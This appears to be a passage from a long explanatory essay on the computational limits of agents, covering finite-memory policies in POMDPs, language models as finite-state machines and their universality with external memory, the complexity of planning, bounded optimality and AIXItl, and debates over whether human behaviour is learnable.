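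The limit also assumes that the rule for updating memory never changes. Cover had earlier found a four-state machine whose error goes to zero, but its rule depends on how many tosses have occurred, and counting them takes ever more memory.

With coins this different, six bits of memory, or 64 states, lower the limit on error to less than one in 100 billion. If the coins instead land heads 51% and 49% of the time, the same six bits leave an error of at least 7.4%.

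The machine in this problem only observes. In the two-armed bandit problem, it must also choose which of two experiments to perform next, so the state of its memory affects what information it receives. Cover and Hellman (1970) solved this problem for fixed memory in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*.

### Hidden states in general

The coin problem is a small POMDP in which the hidden state is the kind of coin and the action is the guess. Every machine with fixed memory has some error in the long run, so an optimal policy needs unlimited memory. In any POMDP, an agent can summarise its history as a *belief*, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each step. But a belief can take infinitely many values, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly may take more and more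 memory over time.

Their main result is that for every POMDP and every margin ε, some finite-memory policy achieves a long-run average reward within ε of the highest achievable. For the coins, nine states with random updates are enough to come within 0.05 of perfect guessing, and thirteen to come within 0.01.

The proof replaces exact beliefs with a coarser record. For each starting state, the agent keeps track of which hidden states are possible now. Since there are finitely many hidden states, the number of possible records is also finite.

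A variation on an example from the paper shows why the sorting matters. A charger starts at the left end of a corridor with probability 1/4 and at the right end with probability 3/4, and it switches ends after every step. The robot has no sensors. Both ends are always possible, so a robot that remembers only what is possible always goes the same way and finds the charger half the time. A robot that also uses one bit to remember whether the number of steps so far is odd or even finds the charger three quarters of the time.

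Remembering a fixed number of recent steps is not always enough. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a POMDP in which the first signal shows which of two systems the agent is in. Later signals can be the same in both systems for any length of time, but the right actions differ. The highest achievable average reward is 5/6, but a policy that uses only the last k steps gets at most 1/2, whatever k is. Keeping the first signal in memory would solve the problem.

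The theorem doesn't give a general way to calculate how many memory states are enough. If a program could do that, it could try every machine of that size and so approximate the highest value of any POMDP, which no program can do.

It also doesn't extend to every kind of goal. Chatterjee and colleagues mention goals about what happens infinitely often that a policy with unlimited memory can achieve with probability 1, but that every finite-memory policy achieves with probability 0. Suppose a robot waters a plant from a bucket and has no sensors, so it can't tell whether the bucket is full. Each stroke of a pump has a one-half chance of filling the bucket if it is empty. The goal is to keep watering the plant forever, but with an empty bucket only finitely many times. If the robot pumps once before the first watering, twice before the second and so on, the expected number of dry waterings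 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it achieves the goal with probability 1.

A robot with fixed memory can't keep increasing the number of strokes. If it always pumps ten times, it will keep watering with an empty bucket, on average once in every 1,024 waterings, so it is certain to fail. If it were scored instead on the share of waterings done with a full bucket, ten strokes would bring it within 0.001 of the maximum.

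### A language model's context is its memory

A language model takes in text and produces the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds the token to the text and repeats. The longest stretch of text it can take in at once is its *context window*. If the model always chooses the same token for the same context, we can treat the context as its memory state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, there are about 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ possible contexts, but it takes only about 68,000 bits to specify one of them.

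In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argued that a fixed language model is equivalent to a finite-state machine. They acknowledge that listing the machine's states and transitions would be hopeless, but the limits on finite-state machines still apply, so no fixed model working alone can match brackets nested to arbitrary depth.

They also argued that a large enough model can simulate any Turing machine that stays within a given amount of tape. Their model treats every possible content of the tape as a separate word. A tape of only 100 squares with two symbols has more than 10³⁰ possible contents, so this is a proof that such a model exists, not a practical design.

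They claim that a "lineage" of better and better models can exceed the power of Turing machines, which is true in a limited sense. Each model could contain the answers to more halting questions than the one before, just as a separate small circuit can give the right answer for each input length. But someone would have to supply those answers. If a program produced each model from the last, using data that a program could also produce, a Turing machine could simulate the entire series.

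### Giving the model paper

Turing's clerk also has only finitely many states of mind and needs paper to carry out long calculations. Several researchers have shown that a language model becomes universal if it has something that plays the role of the paper.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. He connected it to an unlimited external memory and had it simulate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols:

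1. A short program fetches the prompt for the Turing machine's current state and inserts the symbol on the current square.
2. The model's reply contains the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
3. The program copies these into memory and starts again.

The machine's table has 30 entries, two of which are the same, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans tested all 29 with the model set to always choose its most likely token, and every reply was correct. This proves that the simulation works for any length of time, as long as the memory lasts. But it was hard to get the model to follow the table. Some other models failed, and this one could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

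The 2023 experiment relied on a program to manage the memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used the text itself as memory instead. The model reads two symbols from the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol, so the string works as a circular queue. They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules of this kind and found a single prompt that got Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 to apply all of them correctly.

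All but 16 of these rules add one symbol for each symbol the window leaves behind, so the string stays the same length. The other 16 add two. Without those 16, the system could never use more memory than it started with, so it would not be universal.

This method is extremely slow. Moving the simulated tape head one square to the right takes about n³ steps for a string of n symbols, or almost a million calls to the model when the string has 100 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as "unaided", but the string still has to be stored outside its window, and another program has to move the window along.

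### Growing the window

In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the entire memory inside the window and let the window grow. They use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision. The text again serves as a queue. At each step, the network reads a symbol from the oldest token and the machine's current state from the newest, applies the rule for that pair and adds a new token, while the oldest drops out of the window.

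With a window of length s, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of tape proportional to s. In earlier proofs, the window had to grow with the number of steps, which can be far larger than the memory required. For example, a program can solve the puzzle game Sokoban while storing little more than the current position, but it may have to go through an enormous number of positions.

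Li and Wang chose the weights by hand. They also used a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which tokens to use. Their version uses only the highest-scoring token. The weights stay the same whenever the window gets longer, but the signal that marks the oldest token has to move.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to describing such results as proof that a transformer is universal. A model in use has a fixed context window. If the window grows with the input, the proof is about a series of different models, like a series of circuits with one for each input length. It shows how large a window a calculation needs, but not that any one model is universal. This criticism is correct, although it also applies to ordinary computers, which are universal only if someone keeps adding memory.

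### What happens to text that doesn't fit

Cui and colleagues argue that a fixed model's computing power depends mainly on what happens to text that no longer fits in its context window. Many coding assistants have the model replace that text with a summary. If this is the only storage, the system remains a finite-state machine, because a summary of fixed length has finitely many possible contents. Such a system can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are the same, or whether the sum of two arbitrarily long numbers is correct.

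In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) analyses agents that break a task into sub-tasks, finish one at a time and pass back a short result. The unfinished tasks form a stack, and the agent can work only on the top one. If the stack can grow without limit, the agent can match brackets nested to any depth by opening a sub-task for each opening bracket. But it can't check that three counts are equal, for example that a row of As, then Bs, then Cs has the same number of each letter.

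An agent that can also look up the results of any earlier sub-task is universal. The lookup must distinguish an unlimited number of past results, so a fixed list of queries is not enough. Lookup can also save many steps. If each of 30 tasks depends on all the earlier ones, an agent with only a stack may have to repeat shared tasks and take more than 500 million steps, while an agent that looks up earlier results needs only thousands.

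| What the system does with text outside the window | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces it with a short summary | No more than a finite-state machine |
| Keeps a stack of unfinished sub-tasks | As much as a finite-state machine with an unlimited stack |
| Keeps a queue of fixed length | As much as a Turing machine with tape proportional to its input |
| Keeps a queue that can grow | Anything a Turing machine can |
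| Reads and writes an unlimited memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

Only the last two rows describe universal systems, and their storage has to be unlimited.

### Universal systems and trained models

The two experiments by Schuurmans and his colleagues are the only results here that tested trained models. They show that those models could follow a small table without error when given the right prompt. This is enough for universality because a universal machine needs so few rules. A printed card with the same 30 entries, together with a device that looks them up, would also be universal. Cui and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can use a tool to run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model is like.

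A universal system can run any policy that has a program, if the program is already in its memory. Someone still has to write the program, and showing that a model is universal doesn't show that it can do so. Two models may both be universal when connected to the same storage, even if one is far better at working out how to achieve a goal.

Proofs with weights chosen by hand show only that suitable weights exist. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one transformer can compute any computable function if it has the right prompt, but notes that training won't necessarily find such weights. Cui and colleagues add that universality doesn't establish whether a model can learn a method, apply it to new cases or use it reliably.

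Reliability matters more as calculations get longer. Schuurmans could test every prompt because there were only 29. In ordinary use, a model is given contexts that nobody has tested, and it often chooses tokens partly at random. If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of an uncorrected mistake, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through 100,000.

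## How long it takes to compute a good action

A program that never makes a mistake may still take too long, because an agent has to act before some deadline. For some goals, the time needed to find a good action grows enormously with the size of the problem.

Suppose a computer performs a billion steps per second. If a method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, a problem of size 100 takes ten microseconds. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem takes about 40 trillion years, and a computer a thousand times faster could only increase n to about 110 in that time. The first method runs in *polynomial* time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the second runs in *exponential* time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes the Cobham-Edmonds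 thesis that a computer can feasibly solve a problem only if it is in P.

### Planning with and without sight

Planning is easiest when the agent can see the state it is in. Suppose a warehouse robot always knows its state and the probability of each result of each action. It can plan backwards from the last step, where it works out which action brings the highest expected reward in each state. For the step before, it adds each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, which it has just calculated, and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this back to the first step. With S states, A actions and T steps, this takes about S² × A × T multiplications. For 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, the robot can find the best of 4^100,000 possible policies with about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

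If the warehouse has 100 doors that can each be open or closed, the doors alone give it 2¹⁰⁰ states. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of doors.

Now suppose the robot's sensors are off, and it has to choose a sequence of 100 moves in advance. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences. But the robot can compute the expected reward of any one of them by updating the probability of each state 100 times, which takes at most 100 million multiplications. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One such problem is whether some sequence of moves has an expected reward of at least a given amount. In 1987 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time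 method for it would provide one for every other problem in NP.

Šekrst and Skansi give another example. A conference has rooms for 100 of 400 philosophers, and the organiser has a list of pairs who can't stand each other. Checking that a proposed group contains no such pair takes at most 4,950 look-ups, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups. (Šekrst and Skansi's own figure, 3 × 10²⁷, is much too low.)

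If the robot's sensors work but don't reveal everything, it faces a POMDP. Its plan has to cover every possible series of readings, so even writing the plan down may take exponential time. However, the robot can go through the possible futures one at a time, remembering only the branch it is on and the running totals along it. For 44 actions, with two options for each and ten possible observations between one action and the next, it would have to go through about 1.8 × 10⁵⁶ futures but store notes on only 44 steps at a time. As Šekrst and Skansi put it, a machine can reuse space but not time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. But nobody has proved that PSPACE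 contains any problem that isn't in P.

Such a proof exists for chess if the board can be any size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games in a draw. They showed that determining whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can solve such a problem. The proof of this resembles the construction of D, the policy that does the opposite of every program on a list. An exponential-time program can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own text and give the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that no polynomial-time program solves. A fast method for chess on boards of every size could also be used to solve that problem quickly.

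| Planning problem | Class | Is there a polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state, and the states are listed one by one | P | Yes |
| The agent sees nothing, fixed number of steps | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| The agent sees part of the state, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Chess on an n-by-n board | EXPTIME-complete | No |

The P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. Their proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products much like the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026)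 responded by raising his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

### The hash-function goal

SHA-512 is a *hash function*, which turns any message into a string of 512 bits. Changing one letter of the message changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without doing the calculation. Arbital argues that agents are as tractable as their goals. Its example of an "exceptionally intractable" goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible.

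An agent couldn't measure the state of the universe or store a description of it, and even a much easier version of the goal is out of reach. Suppose the agent types a 1,000-bit message and scores 1 if the message's SHA-512 hash is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. If SHA-512 behaves like a random function, each message has one chance in 2⁵¹² of succeeding, so blind search takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ tries on average. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations. If each had been a try, the chance of success would still be less than one in 10³⁴. Settling for a near-best policy doesn't help, because a message whose hash has 511 zeros still scores 0.

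The best policy is very simple, though. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, about 2⁴⁸⁸ should work, and a program that types one of them needs to store only 125 bytes and runs in an instant. Cheap hardware could therefore carry out the policy, but nobody can find it. If the agent instead sees a new target every day and has to type a message with that hash, one stored message isn't enough. The agent then has to do the search itself, unless SHA-512 has a weakness that makes the search shorter.

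AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but no published finding affects SHA-512. In July, Anthropic announced attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a version of the cipher AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argues that the AES-128 attack is no threat to AES, and that it is more significant that the model found nothing stronger. AES and SHA-512 are both symmetric cryptography in the broad sense, which relies more on thorough scrambling than on a single hard mathematical problem.

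On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms but said the US government's new "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, depends entirely on hash functions for its security, and some versions use SHA-512. This is good indirect evidence that the two companies don't know of a serious weakness in SHA-512.

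A quantum computer would shorten the search, but not enough to make the goal practical. Grover's quantum search algorithm would need only about 9 × 10⁷⁶ evaluations of the hash function, but it must perform them one after another. Even at Lloyd's maximum speed for a one-kilogram computer, with one operation per evaluation, this would take almost 400 million times the age of the universe. Dividing the work among 100 such computers would make it only ten times faster.

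### Settling for less than the best

For many other goals, finding a near-best action is much easier than finding the best one. Choosing the most valuable set of parcels that a van can carry is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But a program can get within 1% of the best value in polynomial time.

Other problems have a limit on how close a fast program can get. Suppose a warehouse has two radio channels, and certain pairs of robots interfere with each other if they use the same one. A dispatcher wants to separate as many of these pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each robot separates half of them on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a better method:

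1. Represent each robot by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a ball with many dimensions.
2. Turn the arrows to maximise a total score, in which an interfering pair whose arrows are at an angle θ counts for (1 − cos θ)/2. A standard technique called semidefinite programming does this quickly.
3. Cut the ball in half at random through its centre, and give each half one channel.

The total score in step 2 is at least the largest number of pairs any assignment can separate, because an assignment is the special case where every arrow points in one of two opposite directions. The random cut separates a pair with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the pair's arrows. This probability is always at least 0.878 times the pair's score, and the ratio is lowest when θ is about 134 degrees. On average, the method therefore separates at least 87.8% of the best possible number of pairs.

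The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more, unless P = NP. In a unique game, a player colours the points of a network, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If it is possible to obey all the rules, the player can easily find out how by trying each colour for one point, because that colour determines the colours of all the points connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks in which a player can obey nearly all the rules from networks in which a player can obey hardly any.

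An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October 2026, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified a version of the proof. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is therefore NP-hard for a range of optimisation problems. A fast program that guaranteed the dispatcher 88% of the best result in every warehouse would prove that P = NP.

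For some problems, even a near-best answer is hard to compute. In the closest vector problem, the task is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location in a space with many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that this problem is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions. Looking for a near-best action is often a good strategy, but whether it saves time depends on the goal and on how large a loss is acceptable.

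### Does it matter which computer?

These classes would be of little use if every new type of computer changed them. A Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards in a few times n steps. A machine with one tape needs about n² steps because it has to keep moving between the ends of the string. Both step counts are polynomial in n. The *extended Church-Turing thesis* is the general claim that a Turing machine, perhaps with coin flips, can simulate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. Neither Church nor Turing proposed it, and it could be false even if the original thesis is true.

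Copeland and Shagrir note that Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for finding the prime factors of large numbers is a possible counterexample. It runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for an ordinary one. Some computer scientists reply that a large quantum computer isn't a physically reasonable machine. That reply became harder to defend in December 2024, when Google reported that a chip with 105 quantum bits had taken less than five minutes to do a calculation that would take a leading supercomputer an estimated 10²⁵ years. However, the calculation was a test with no practical use, and the estimate assumes that nobody finds a much faster method for an ordinary computer.

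The same assumption is a weak point in the argument from Shor's algorithm. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In late November 2026 there were rumours that Anthropic had found a fast factoring method. Quanta Magazine reported that the company instead announced an attack on a little-used encryption scheme, and that the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. The joint statement of 5 December doesn't settle whether factoring is hard, because it doesn't include which mathematical problems turned out to be easier than expected. The extended thesis is probably false, but the case against it depends on factoring, or some similar problem, being hard for ordinary computers.

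For most planning problems, a quantum computer would make less difference. Grover's algorithm reduces a search through 2ⁿ possibilities to about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is still exponential, and nobody has found a quantum algorithm that solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

Stranger physics might allow a machine to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Mygdalas (2026), in *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity*, considers a theory in which matter is quantum but gravity is classical and responds only to the average distribution of matter. In this theory, two almost identical quantum states can diverge rapidly, which ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't allow. A machine could encode whether a puzzle has a solution as a tiny difference in the state of one heavy quantum bit, then let gravity amplify the difference until it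 can be measured. Mygdalas takes this as evidence that gravity must be quantum too. This treats the extended Church-Turing thesis as a law of nature, much as physicists treat the impossibility of perpetual motion, but there is far less evidence for the thesis.

### Hard problems and ordinary ones

The main objection to applying these results to real agents is that complexity classes describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, whereas an agent faces particular problems of limited size. The theorem about n-by-n chess doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed number of positions, and chess programs beat every human without solving the game. Engineers routinely check chip designs by translating them into logical formulas with millions of variables. Finding values that make such a formula true is NP-complete, but their programs often succeed because formulas from real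 designs have structure the programs can exploit.

A theoretical speedup can be just as irrelevant in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method for solving a basic version of this logical problem takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is too long for any computer to store. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains a less extreme example, a faster algorithm for finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. For a list of n numbers, the best guaranteed running time had been about 2^(0.5n) since 1974, and the new one is 2^(0.49n). With 100 numbers, this halves the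 work, ignoring constant factors.

Aaronson acknowledges in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time is an imperfect guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. He argues that such cases are uncommon and that polynomial time usually does correspond to what computers can manage. The algorithm Szeider examined is a real exception, but for most everyday tasks, such as sorting lists or finding routes, the algorithms have small exponents and run fast.

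Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple logical language for describing whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that any circuit that decides which sentences of up to 610 characters are true needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Like Shannon's argument about circuits, this result applies to a fixed input size and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Unlike the functions Shannon counted, this problem has a short definition, and someone might want the answers.

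Some agents face worst cases because another agent seeks them out. A code-maker chooses problems that are hard for everyone else, and an opponent in a game steers toward positions that the agent handles badly. P ≠ NP alone wouldn't guarantee that code-makers can find such problems, since the hard cases might be too rare or too difficult to generate. Theorems about how difficulty grows with problem size don't apply to SHA-512, because its output always has 512 bits. The evidence that it is hard to reverse is that cryptographers have tried for more than twenty years and failed.

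How much the objection matters therefore depends on the claim. N-by-n chess is enough to refute the claim that a machine can always find a near-best action quickly, whatever its goal. For a robot with one job in one warehouse, an NP-completeness proof is mainly a reason not to promise the best plan every time. Timing the robot's program on the warehouse's actual orders would be much more informative.

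## Finding the best program for a given machine

A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so if every program has a definite expected utility, at least one is best for a given goal and class of environments. This holds even for goals with no best policy. In the waiting example, where first acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t, a deterministic machine with m memory states that hasn't acted by step m will repeat itself forever and never act, so it can earn at most 1 − 1/m.

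None of Hellman and Cover's eight-state machines for telling two coins apart is the best, because the probabilities in them can take any value from 0 to 1. A real computer stores each probability in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many designs, and at least one of them is the best.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a class of environments E if no other program that runs on M has a higher expected utility:

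l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when M runs l, averaged over the environments in E according to their probabilities.

The machine's speed matters because the environment keeps running while the agent computes, and the agent's inaction during that time becomes part of its history. A policy is *computable* if some program eventually outputs the right action, but *feasible* on M only if a program on M outputs the action when it is due. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find a perfect move in any chess position, but in a tournament it would run out of time on its first move.

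Russell and Subramanian use the example of chess on a PC with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the PC can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

The agent could instead work out, before each move, how long to think. But working that out also takes time, and may be harder than choosing the move. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because the designer chooses the whole program before the agent starts running.

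The best program for a given machine may still be very bad at achieving the goal. Suppose an agent is given a new SHA-512 hash every day and has to type a message that produces it. As far as anyone knows, even the best program that a laptop can run will score almost exactly zero.

### Sorting the mail

Finding a bounded-optimal program is practical in some simple cases. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. The sorter can run several neural networks on each letter in sequence. When the next letter arrives, the sorter uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished. The designer has to choose which networks to run and in what order.

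Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within the next ten seconds, and the current letter scores 0 if the sorter has no answer by then. A quick network takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes three seconds and is right 90% of the time. The quick network finishes in time for 90% of letters, so alone it averages 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The slow one finishes in time for 70% and averages 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Running the quick one and then the slow one, which finishes at four seconds, averages 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the sorter has a rough answer ready while it works on a better one. If the sorter knew when the next letter would arrive, it would do best to run only the most accurate network that could finish in time.

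The simulation included 40 candidate networks. The best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at six letters a minute, the arrival rate that suited both, and it needed no extra hardware. Running a less accurate network after a more accurate one never helps, but ruling out such sequences still leaves 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best sequence piece by piece in roughly a million steps. It can do this because only each network's running time and accuracy matter, whereas most programs can't be summarized so simply.

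### Allowing for a faster machine

Which program is best may depend on small details of the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

V*(l, M, n) is the lowest value that l achieves on M in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a version of M that is k times faster or has k times as much memory. So l may need k times the speed or memory to match its rivals, but k stays fixed however complex the environments become.

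This standard makes it possible to handle unknown deadlines. Suppose a designer has the best program for each known deadline. The agent can run the programs for deadlines of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, in order, and use the best answer it has when time runs out. If time runs out after t seconds, the first program with a deadline of at least t has a deadline below 2t, and that program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t seconds on the original machine. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all in time, and does at least as well as the original machine would have done with the best program for a deadline of t seconds.

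A factor of four is easy to accept, since a faster computer may make up for it, but the definition allows any fixed factor, however large.

### AIXItl

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent for unfamiliar environments, has no program, but Hutter also designed a computable version called *AIXItl*. It considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them t steps of computing time per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the observation and reward that follow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how it works:

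1. Before acting, AIXItl goes through all strings of a chosen length and picks out those that prove, for some program, that the program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs are about and discards any that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would collect from then on.
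4. If a program hasn't finished after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to 0.
5. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.
6. It receives the next observation and reward and goes back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always output "go left" and an estimate of a trillion would win every time. The proofs guarantee that no estimate is higher than the program's expected reward according to AIXI's weights. Nobody can compute that expected reward exactly, because it is a sum over infinitely many possible environments. But if rewards are never negative, adding up only some of the terms always gives an underestimate, which is easy to prove.

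In every cycle, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits on length and time and has a short enough proof. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, puts the computing time at about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. If l is 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, running every program for a single step takes about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ operations. By Lloyd's estimate, that is more than the observable universe has performed so far. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

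A program may also choose excellent actions without being able to justify them. A strong chess program is probably like this, since it would be very hard to prove how much reward its moves will bring. Its provable estimates would be low, so AIXItl would ignore its moves. AIXItl may also follow a different program in each cycle, so every program has to be able to continue plans that others began. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

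AIXItl isn't bounded-optimal for the machine it runs on, either. Even if l is only 20 bits, AIXItl uses about a million times as much computing time as each of the programs it compares. A single program given all that time might do much better, and the guarantee doesn't cover that program. Like AIXI, AIXItl also depends on the choice of universal machine, so its estimates can be correct by AIXI's weights and still be a poor guide to the real environment.

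### Learning from examples

Engineers usually find programs by training a neural network, adjusting its weights until it fits a large number of examples. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no method of this kind can, in any realistic amount of time, produce a program that behaves like a person.

They imagine an engineer who works in ideal conditions, with error-free examples of what people do in different situations and any learning method, present or future. The engineer has to find a program of at most K bits that does something a person might do slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ contains the ones that people might show in situation s, the program A has to satisfy

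Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

For example, if people might do either of two things out of ten possible actions, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε. ε may shrink as the descriptions of the situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length.

The proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Each example in the puzzle is a string of bits followed by a single bit. Either some short, fast program always predicts the single bit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to tell which. A fast learning method that met the engineer's requirement would make it easy. We could present the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, let the method produce a program, and test that program on new examples. If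 it did noticeably better than chance, we would know that a perfect program exists. So no such method can exist unless randomized programs can solve every problem in NP quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately" and are at best "decoys" for human minds.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this proof wrongly treats human behaviour as if it could be anything that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn from human examples and still fail on Hirahara's puzzles. The same proof would also show that nobody can train a program to tell bright images from dark ones, even though that is easy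 to do. The proof does establish that every fast learning method fails on some source of examples, and a cryptographic hash function is probably one such source.

People can follow almost any algorithm by rote, including a hash function, and someone might use this to try to repair the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do it, and that learning may be much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. A proof would also have to take into account that every learning method favours some patterns over others. The networks that first did well at recognising photographs had a design that suited images, and some other design may suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable.

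This objection seems decisive against the proof. The conclusion that existing systems don't resemble people even approximately is also hard to reconcile with language models, which predict the next word of human text far better than chance. No single system can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the length of the situations, but this conclusion goes well beyond the theorem.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues that evolution, a physical process, has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, evolution could have succeeded only if P = NP or through exponentially unlikely luck. This is a weaker reply to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

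For most goals, a program doesn't need to behave like a person. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted translation of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The translation meets its goal if the new code works, even if a person would have written it differently.

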